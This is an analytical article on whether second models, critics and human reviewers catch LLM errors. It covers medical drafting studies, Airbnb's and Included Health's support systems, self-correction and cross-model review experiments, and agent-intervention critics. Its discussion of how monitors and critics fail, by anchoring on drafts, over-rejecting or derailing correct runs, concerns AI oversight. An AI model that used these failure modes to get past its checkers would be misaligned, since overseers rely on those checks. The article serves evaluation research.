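The reviewers approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but the raters thought 26 of the 60 had not received the right edits. Some of this difference may be disagreement between physicians. The study did not place the cases in a particular clinic, and reviewers said they sometimes edited for other readers, such as colleagues or the billing department. The reviewers also had no special training for the task.

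Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. In interviews, the reviewers said the editing was mentally demanding.

### Mistakes that pass a human reviewer

Requiring a physician to approve a message protects the patient only if the physician notices its errors. Biro and colleagues tested in 2025 whether physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics, and 13 to 15 did not adequately address the errors, according to an epocrates summary. The messages were fictitious, so the physicians may have read them less carefully than real ones.

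In live use, staff discard most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts available to them. The system wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that uptake was low in live pilots and that nearly all drafts needed editing. These figures measure how useful the drafts were, not how many errors reached patients.

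Another version of AMIE has interviewed real patients with a physician watching. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version told patients about possible diagnoses. The supervising physician did not approve each message in advance but could interrupt a chat. Supervisors never had to stop a chat under the four preset safety criteria, but they spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

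The study has since appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), so the preprint's three may be an undercount. The study had no safety stops in 100 chats, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. The patients were also at lower risk than the public, because clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints.

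Keeping the transcript as evidence helps only if someone has time to read it. The clinicians who later saw these patients received the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read either before the appointment.

### Fewer hallucinations without a critic

A multi-agent system can also reduce errors without checking finished answers. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends treatment for strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. One agent, DeepSeek-R1, condenses the case file into a structured summary. A second takes the model under test through four diagnostic steps based on clinical guidelines. A third limits the answer to four options: clot-dissolving drugs, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment,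 or a finding that the patient has not had this kind of stroke.

Averaged over the models tested, hallucinations occurred in 33.6% of outputs from a single model and 20.6% from the multi-agent system. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, the system still hallucinated in 10.9% of cases and omitted details in 14.7%. None of the agents is a critic or verifier, so the improvement is evidence for preparing the input and restricting the output, but doesn't show whether reviewing a draft helps.

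An ablation measured how each part affected accuracy. For treatment recommendations, the four steps added 6.3 percentage points over direct prompting and the fixed options added 3.8, while the summary added only 0.6. For classifying the cause of the stroke, the summary added 4.1 points and the fixed options lowered accuracy by 5.1. A short list of answers seems to work better for choosing between treatments than for a diagnosis with many possible causes. The ablation does not show which part reduced the hallucinations.

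Yan and colleagues do not report matching the computation used by the single models and the multi-agent system. Each single model answered in one turn, while the multi-agent system added at least a summary by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, even when the model under test had only 14 billion. A fairer baseline would give a single model the four steps and the four options in one prompt and allow it the same total computation as the multi-agent system.

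The researchers also gave physicians the system's recommendations along with the case files. The physicians' treatment decisions were correct 88.6% of the time with this help and 73.1% without it, and less experienced physicians improved the most. However, the description of this experiment conflicts with its statistics. Yan and colleagues write that a single physician evaluated each of the 161 cases, but their confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.27 to 3.60, is far too narrow for 161 decisions. It would fit roughly 2,000 decisions, about as many as 12 physicians would make if they each judged every case.

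### Airbnb's two-model assistant

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe a change to Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. Previously, one large model chose what to do and wrote the reply. In the new system, a large model chooses the lookups, actions and transfers to staff, and a smaller model writes the reply from a record in a fixed format. The record includes the goal, permitted actions, retrieved passages, facts about the customer, policy limits and earlier tool results.

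An earlier, shorter version of the record contained only the passages to be cited and left out context the writer needed, such as why a certain action was unavailable. Zhao and colleagues give no figures for this, but it is a practical example of a synthesiser receiving too little context.

They first compared the systems by replay, running both on the same customer requests while customers saw only the old system's replies. On about 1,000 turns, references to actions that did not exist fell from 2.14% to zero, because the new system's code blocks any action missing from the record. Errors in attributing facts about the customer rose from 0.12% to 6.19%. Some of these were only incomplete citations, but in others the writer stated a value that the record did not contain. The code checks that a field is in the record, but not that the reply gives its value correctly. At the refund desk, this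 kind of check would accept a wrong delivery date if the record had a delivery date field.

The new system is also more selective about which reservation it shows the customer. The share of correct choices rose from 8.3% to 89.1%, but the share of relevant reservations found fell from 75.2% to 67.3%. As with NOD's strict Director, caution had a drawback. In 6,945 turns, the old system showed a reservation or listing and the new one chose none. Only 48% of the new system's replies in those turns were correct.

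Before giving the new system to more customers, Airbnb had 28 annotators review 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the checks for correctness and source support but failed a separate risk gate, so Airbnb did not expand its use. This shows that a system can meet accuracy targets and still pose unacceptable risks, though one blocked version is not enough to show how reliable the gate is.

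Zhao and colleagues then compared five categories of risk, again on replayed requests.

| Risk | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation or refund | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| General | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| False promise | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Tax | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Medical records | 0.0% | 0.1% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the samples of 2,795 and 2,318 replies are too small to rule out a modest increase. For cancellations and refunds, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.3. Zhao and colleagues say the comparison does not prove that the systems are equally safe. The rates come from automatic classifiers that the team calibrated against experts' labels.

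Replay compares two systems on identical requests without exposing customers to the new one. It cannot show how a conversation with the new system would continue, because each customer's next message answers the old system's reply. To measure that, Airbnb ran a live test with 1,328 users on the old system and 1,346 on the new one. The new system offered to connect the customer to a person in 2.49% of replies, compared with 9.56% for the old one, but staff took over nearly the same share of conversations (8.20%, compared with 8.56%). Customers solved their problems without staff 5.1 percentage points more often with the new system, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

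The final checks and reply formatting took a median of 0.7 seconds, compared with a median of 4.8 seconds for the whole process. Planning and lookups took most of the rest. Airbnb also changed the prompts and the models' training during the switch, so the live results show the combined effect of all these changes, not just of separating choosing from writing.

### Included Health's risk classifier

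The health company Included Health put a risk classifier in front of an assistant based on GPT-4. The classifier sorts questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and sends the riskier ones to staff. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* summarises a pilot that offered the assistant to half of the company's patients in the summer of 2025. Clinicians judged that 96% of the replies they reviewed were accurate and that 80% of the queries were classified appropriately.

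The guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases. According to the company, the assistant still gave accurate guidance in those cases and directed the patients to suitable care. Since 20% of queries were misclassified, missed high-risk questions can explain only a small part of the errors. Many of the others may have been routine questions that the classifier rated too risky, which would take up staff time but not endanger patients. The summary does not break down the errors, but it reports that the new classifier sent 65% fewer standard-risk questions straight to staff.

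According to a press release from Included Health (2026), clinicians reviewed every clinical interaction daily for seven weeks. Because patients had already received the replies, this audit could not keep a dangerous answer from the first patient, but it could reveal the answer within a day and help the company correct the classifier.

A company's published figures about its own service can show that the system ran with real patients and what its reviewers found. They are weaker evidence of safety here because the summary omits the number of conversations and the number of high-risk cases. A miss rate of 1.7% could mean one missed case in 60 or 17 in 1,000, and with only 60 cases the true rate would be very uncertain. The company also chose which results to report, although the full paper passed peer review at *NEJM Catalyst*.

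A randomised trial would provide a comparison that these figures lack. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced such a trial by Google and Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

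## Does a second model's review beat the stronger model alone?

Airbnb and Included Health tested whole systems, so their results don't isolate the effect of having a second model review the draft. Researchers can measure that effect with questions that have known answers, if they also have each model answer every question alone. Otherwise, a reviewer that is better at the task than the generator will look like a good checker.

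### Self-correction since 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by having them answer questions, criticise their own answers and then answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, every model's accuracy had fallen on every test. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant.

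Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but their tests favored it. Some used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. In others, the review prompt had better task instructions than the original prompt. On one writing task, the Self-Refine loop of Madaan and colleagues had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and the loop lowered the score to 75.1.

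Review also uses extra model calls, which could instead be used for more attempts at the question. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and the vote scored 88.2%. The debate did score higher than a single answer (76.7%) and the three-answer vote (82.5%) that the original study of debate had also used as a comparison, but both of those take fewer model calls.

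Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside information, such as the result of running a program, when it had been trained on many examples of feedback, or when the answer split into parts that were easy to check. The main difficulty was finding the error, since models could usually revise well once they knew what was wrong.

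Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to recognise and fix their own mistakes while they reason. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft program, then wrote the final program without being able to run any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts spoiled | Cost per problem |
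|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 gained 13 points from reviewing its own work, so the 2023 finding no longer holds for every model. Claude gained nothing, perhaps because it already checks more before it answers. On its own, Claude took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether choosing between two independent GPT-5.5 attempts would have helped as much as the review.

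Claude's review raised the score of GPT-5.5's drafts by 18 points, but Claude alone solved two more problems than the pair did, at about half the price.

### Gain over the generator, gain over the stronger model

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They formed 48 pairs from 12 freely downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The test questions covered mathematics (2,500), general knowledge (2,500), programming (832) and reasoning (901), and software graded every answer. Both models in a pair answered alone, then each reviewed the other's answers, giving 96 review directions. The reviewer read the question and the full answer, with a warning that the answer might be wrong. It then kept or corrected the answer and wrote out a complete solution.

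Let g be the generator's accuracy alone, s the accuracy of the stronger model alone, and f the accuracy after review. Then

gain over the generator = f − g,

gain over the stronger model = f − s.

In one pairing tested on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.9% alone and Qwen3-8B solved 80.6% alone. When Qwen reviewed Llama's answers, accuracy was about 74%, which was 33.2 points above Llama alone but 6.4 points below Qwen alone. Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of improvement capability transfer, meaning that a stronger reviewer supplies answers it could have given without seeing the draft. They reserve "verification" for accuracy beyond what either model achieves alone.

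The table sorts the 96 directions by whether the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. When the weaker model reviews, the generator is the stronger model, so the middle two outcomes cannot occur.

| Accuracy after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Below the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Above the generator, below the stronger model | 22 | – |
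| Above the generator, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Above both models | 1 | 8 |

Review beat the stronger model in only nine of the 96 comparisons, and about two such results could arise by chance. On average, accuracy after review was 3.1 points below the stronger model's own accuracy when the stronger model reviewed, and 1.6 points below it when the weaker model did. In the worst case Zhang and Shrestha describe, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's programming accuracy by 12 points.

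Seven of the nine successes came from a weaker model reviewing one that was at most 7 points better. But of the 26 weaker reviewers less than 8 points behind, seven improved on the stronger model's results and seven made them significantly worse. The successful reviewers were no better than the harmful ones at contributing right answers of their own. But when only the generator was right, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time with the successful reviewers and 72% of the time with the harmful ones.

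### How a reviewer loses an answer it knows

One problem is to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes do, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but then copied Llama's incomplete list and answered 10.

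Reviewers tend to anchor on the answer they are shown, following it even when they would have been right alone. On questions that the reviewer had solved alone and the generator had not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Most of the wrong final answers repeated the generator's answer.

Anchoring loses most of the gain that a second model could bring. In an average pair, 7.5% of all questions were ones that the weaker model solved on its own and the stronger one missed. An ideal choice between the two independent answers would add those 7.5 points. An ideal choice between the generator's answer and the reviewed one would add only 0.6 points when the stronger model reviews and 2.8 when the weaker one does.

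Zhang and Shrestha then checked whether a second pass of any kind would lose right answers. They used the same prompt to have the same reviewers review their own earlier answers. On questions the other model had missed, the reviewers kept 467 of their 468 right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 in general knowledge. When they reviewed the other model's answers to those questions, they kept only 306 and 218. The other model's answer therefore caused most of the loss. The control also shows that reviewers tend to keep whatever answer they see, including their own.

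The standard prompt instructed reviewers to keep a correct solution, which might have encouraged them to follow the draft. A second prompt replaced that instruction with one to commit to their own answer before using the draft. In four directions, when a reviewer had been right alone and the draft was wrong, it kept its right answer 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the standard prompt. Reviewers that committed to the right answer almost always kept it. But the draft was already in their input, and they often committed to a different answer from the one they had given alone. In mathematics, they frequently skipped this step.

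Most of these tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised the number of mathematics problems Qwen3-8B solved alone from 414 to 482 out of 500, but it was still 2.8 points less accurate when reviewing Llama-3.1-8B's answers than when working alone. It had largely stopped copying Llama, whose answers replaced only 3 of the 18 right answers it lost. It still followed Qwen3-32B, which ran without extended reasoning and was now the less accurate of the two. Working alone, Qwen3-8B had solved 64 problems that Qwen3-32B missed. As reviewer, it got 21 of them wrong, 14 by switching to Qwen3-32B's answer. When both models used extended reasoning, they solved 96–98% of the problems alone, which left too little room to measure any benefit from review.

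*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that more deliberation did not reduce a related effect, the influence of an irrelevant number in a prompt. Longer reasoning may therefore weaken anchoring in some cases, but it does not do so reliably.

### Two answers and a choice between them

Zhang and Shrestha estimate the cost of a model call as

parameters × (tokens read + tokens written).

By this measure, review cost 2.8 times as much as using the stronger model alone when the stronger model was the reviewer, and 2.6 times as much when the weaker model was. The reviewer has to read the generator's whole answer and then write nearly as much as it would have written alone.

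The same two calls can produce two independent answers instead. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose between them using simple measurements, such as the length of each answer, the probabilities the models gave their own words, and whether the answers agreed. This selector was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone and cost 1.9 times as much. It was significantly better in 19 of the 48 pairs and significantly worse in none. It beat review by 4.2 points when the stronger model reviewed and by 2.7 when the weaker one did.

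The selector's price advantage over review is less certain than its accuracy advantage. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one. If it costs four times as much, review falls to 2.2 and 2.0 times the stronger model's cost, while the selector stays at 1.9. The selector also needs labelled questions from the task, 1,000 per pair in mathematics and general knowledge. A rule that used no labels and picked the answer with the higher average word probability was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone. Some services will not find a gain of 1.2 points worth nearly double the cost.

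Zhang and Shrestha's results cover only part of what a checked pipeline does. Their models are small by current standards, although Xiang and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern in two much more capable models. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers had no tools and were not trained as verifiers, whereas SAFE's trained verifier improved on the model it came from. Zhang and Shrestha also measured only whether answers were correct, so their study doesn't show how well reviewers catch broken rules. A reviewer with the refund policy in its prompt may find a forbidden promise more easily than a missing prime, because it can compare the draft with a written rule. This needs a separate test, again with the stronger model alone as the baseline, because GPT-5.1 alone outperformed most of the NOD pipelines built on smaller models in retail.

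### Two reviewers that list errors

Reviewers can also report problems without rewriting anything. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Each of ten review arrangements ran three times on every item, for 900 sessions. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

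One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference was significant (p = 0.006), but it doesn't show that mixing models caused the improvement, because GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that was not significant. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

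The main comparison also used one of the better combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The material was in Korean, and the scoring software matched the reviewers' comments partly by Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

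Merging two lists of reported errors can only increase the number of errors found, whereas a reviewer that rewrites can make a right answer wrong. But merging also adds false alarms. Only about 30% of the problems that Claude and GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real mistakes Claude made while writing. Someone or something still has to decide which reports to act on.

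### Hiding the draft

Chain-of-Verification tries to prevent anchoring by keeping the draft away from the model that checks it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, all carried out by the same model:

1. The model writes a draft, such as a list of politicians born in New York that includes Hillary Clinton.
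2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions, here with "Chicago".
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in its prompt. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate call that includes neither the draft nor the other questions. The gap between the two versions measures the effect of hiding the draft. For biographies written by Llama 65B, an automatic score for factual accuracy was 55.9 without checking, 60.8 with the joint version and 63.7 with the factored one. When the factored version also explicitly compared each answer with the draft, the score rose to 71.4.

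Much of the benefit seems to come from asking about one fact at a time. When asked for lists of people, Llama got only about 17% of the names in its drafts right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions that contained the claim, because the model tended to agree with a claim whether or not it was true. At the refund desk, "When did the carrier deliver the parcel?" is therefore safer than "Did the parcel come last Thursday?"

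Checking also removed correct material. In the version that did best on lists of people, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare the method with other uses of the same number of model calls.

Hiding the draft in step 3 keeps the model from copying it, but the draft still influences the steps before and after. The model writes its questions from the draft, so it is unlikely to ask about something the draft left out, such as the customer's warranty. It also sees the draft again when it writes the final version. The answers come from the model's own memory, and as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, a model without outside data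 may confirm its own mistake. Checking the carrier's record would solve that problem for a delivery date.

A checker that works independently can also become anchored to its own answer. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), a judging model solved a programming task before seeing any candidate programs, then compared each candidate with its own solution. On one task the judge's solution was correct, and the number of faulty programs it scored highly fell from at least 90 of 96 to zero. On another task its solution was wrong, and the number rose from about 40 to 50 in one run and to 75 in the other.

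Zhang and Shrestha saw something similar when they added a third call that showed the reviewer both independent answers without saying whose they were. When only the reviewer had been right, the share of correct final answers rose from 42% to nearly 80%. But when only the generator had been right, that share fell from 86% to between 53% and 60%, because reviewers often went back to their own wrong answers. Stronger reviewers did slightly better than the stronger model alone on these disputed questions, but worse than the two-call selector. Weaker reviewers did worse than in ordinary review.

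### Approving, choosing and rewriting

Pipelines often use a small model to check a larger one because it is cheap and fast. Whether that makes sense depends on what the small model is allowed to do with the draft.

Rewriting is the riskiest job to give the small model. To improve a wrong draft, it has to produce a right answer that the larger model missed, and any mistake it makes goes straight into the reply. In Xiang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program that Claude had written with one that used a different method and failed. The prompt required the reviewer to submit a final program every time, and Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking it whether to intervene. That should protect good drafts from a weaker reviewer, though it would not help the reviewer notice a bad one.

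Choosing between two models' answers limits the damage a review can do, because a selector cannot spoil an answer that both models got right, though it also cannot repair one that both got wrong. The selector can be very small, but it needs a second full answer to choose from. Several weak verifiers can also pick the best of a stronger model's attempts, and Zhang and Shrestha cite earlier work in which this improved the stronger model's results.

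Approving is the least demanding role for a second model. A verifier that only returns a verdict, like those in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), can't insert a false date into a reply. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier can notice that one step does not follow from the last without knowing the subject, but it needs knowledge of its own to catch a confident factual error. A pipeline can supply the relevant facts in the structured state, so a small model might reasonably check a refund reply against the delivery date and the policy. It could still be anchored by the reply and approve too readily. Zhang and Shrestha tested only reviewers that wrote the final answer, so their figures of 40% and 17% do not measure how often a model that only approves or rejects would miss an error.

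*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends recording whether a checker finds a specific inconsistency, whether it leaves the answer alone when it finds none, and whether the final answer changes. These records would show when a supposed verifier is just writing another solution.

Testing whether the checker can do the task itself is also worthwhile. Gozel gave each judging model three attempts at each programming task, at a cost of a few pence per model. The larger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, solved one task only once in three attempts, and it had given high scores to at least 90 of 96 faulty programs for that task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the same task all three times and, as a judge, gave high scores to only 4 of 96 faulty programs.

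## When a critic's intervention makes results worse

A critic that can do the task itself may still lower a pipeline's success rate, because the software acts on its verdicts. When the critic flags a run in progress, the software may undo the last step, add a warning or start again. Any of these can save a failing run, but can also cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. At the refund desk, a mistaken objection to a valid refund might lead the agent to repeat its questions and then transfer the customer to staff.

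### The break-even condition

Let p be the share of runs that fail without a critic. The critic's recall, r, is the share of those failing runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of successful runs that it flags. Intervening on a flagged run rescues a failing one with probability a and derails a successful one with probability b. The success rate then changes by

p × r × a − (1 − p) × f × b,

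so intervention helps only if p × r × a is greater than (1 − p) × f × b. Solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p* = (f × b) / (r × a + f × b).

Suppose a critic flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, and that intervention fixes 20% of the flagged failures but causes 50% of the flagged successes to fail. The table shows these rates applied to 1,000 runs of two tasks.

| | Task that fails 10% of the time | Task that fails 70% of the time |
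|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 90 of 100 | 630 of 700 |
| Failing runs rescued | 18 | 126 |
| Successful runs flagged | 90 of 900 | 30 of 300 |
| Successful runs derailed | 45 | 15 |
| Success rate | 90.0% → 87.3% | 30.0% → 41.1% |

The break-even failure rate is 21.7%, so the same critic makes results worse on the easier task and better on the harder one. The critic would break even on the easier task if its false-alarm rate fell to 4% or the rescue rate rose to 50%. Even a perfect critic would add only two points on that task, because intervention rescues just a fifth of the 100 failing runs.

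### An accurate critic and a 26-point loss

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, one method undid the agent's last action, while the other kept the action and added a warning. Each method could intervene up to three times in a run of up to 15 actions. The researchers tested both methods with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, making four versions.

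The experiments used HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles; GAIA, which involves web research and other tool use; and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
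| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, which the agents usually completed, MiniMax lost about 26 points when the software undid actions and 27 to 29 when it added warnings. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld (p = 0.014). This is weak evidence because it was the best result from four versions, and Vasudev and colleagues call it directional. On GAIA, the critic made Qwen's results worse even though Qwen failed 81% of the tasks without it, but that benchmark had only 30 tasks.

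Adjusting the critic did not solve the problem. Qwen's success on HotPotQA stayed between 43% and 54% at six thresholds between 40% and 90%, below the 57% it reached without a critic. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold, so most of the harm seems to have come from the interruptions themselves. More detailed feedback raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

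Nearly all the derailed runs had an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer. After the software undid that step, the agent often dropped the answer and began a needless search, which set off more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. A stricter rule that allowed intervention only after step 5 still left Qwen at 53%.

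They also recommend choosing between finished runs when there is enough computing power for the extra runs. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs known to fail would have added 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two complete runs would have added 7 to 11. Real critics and selectors would gain less, but a selector cannot disrupt a run because it acts only after the run has finished.

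### What a 50-task pilot can predict

Vasudev and colleagues propose running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the critic (corresponding to r × a), and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that fail with it (corresponding to f × b). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen, the two rates were about 12% and 56%, giving a break-even failure rate of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which is above break-even, so the rule predicted a gain, and the critic did produce one in the test on all 202 tasks.

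That is the only pilot prediction they test. The losses on HotPotQA and GAIA also fit the rule, but the rates there were calculated from the same results they are meant to explain, so the fit follows from arithmetic. The ALFWorld estimate is also imprecise. The reported percentages match three passes over the 50 tasks with 16 successes in total, nine of which became failures with the critic. Nine out of 16 is compatible with a true disruption rate from 33% to 77%, which would put the break-even point between 73% and 87% even if the recovery rate were exact.

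Comparing two separate runs is also a problem because agents' results vary by chance. An agent that completes a task one time in nine will usually fail on a second attempt, with or without a critic, so some of the 56% is probably due to chance. A better pilot would also run the tasks twice without the critic to measure how many results change anyway.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by copying a run partway through and turning off random word choice. One copy continued, and the other first looked at its surroundings again. In 106 ALFWorld tasks where the agent had received out-of-date information, the second look rescued 17 runs and derailed 10. Where the information had been correct, it rescued two and derailed six.

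For a service that rarely fails, a 50-task pilot can detect a large loss from adding a critic but not a small one. With a 10% failure rate, about 45 of the tasks would succeed without the critic. Even if the critic disrupted none of them, the true disruption rate could still be as high as 7.9%, enough to lower the success rate by seven percentage points.

### Rejecting more or discriminating better

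A checker can also appear to improve when it has only become stricter. Suppose three checkers each review 100 faulty and 100 correct drafts.

| Checker | Faulty drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Stricter | 85 | 45 | 40 |
| More discriminating | 85 | 20 | 65 |

Both new checkers catch 25 more faulty drafts than the original, but the stricter one also rejects 25 more correct drafts. The last column measures how well each checker distinguishes faulty drafts from correct ones, so a checker that rejected everything would score zero.

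Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) used this measure in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* to study how many planned actions a checker should review at once. They prepared pairs of plans that were identical except for the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. A wrong action might cancel another customer's order or exchange an item for the wrong variant. Checkers judged each plan separately, approving or rejecting its last one, two, three, five or eight actions together. Any earlier actions had already run, and the checkers could see their results. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on retail tasks. The last column assumes that a rejection is as likely to rescue a faulty plan as to derail a correct one (a = b).

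| Actions reviewed at once | Faulty plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | Difference, in points | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 34.6 | 35% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 60.2 | 20% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 34.7 | 38% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 10.8 | 47% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.5 | 49% |

Reviewing eight actions at once gave the best results on faulty plans, but Llama then also rejected 29 of the 31 correct plans. All six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, distinguished correct plans from faulty ones best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time, both on these tasks and on tasks involving several apps.

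The main reason is that the actions under review have not run yet, so the checker cannot see their results. If it reviews an order lookup and a refund together, it must judge the refund without the lookup's result. When Han and colleagues supplied those results for the eight-action retail plans, Llama rejected only 29% of the correct ones, and the difference rose from 3.5 to 49 points. On the app tasks, supplying the results removed only 38% of the increase in wrong rejections, so there was another cause. A service agent's checker can avoid much of this by reviewing each change just before it takes effect, after the lookups have finished.

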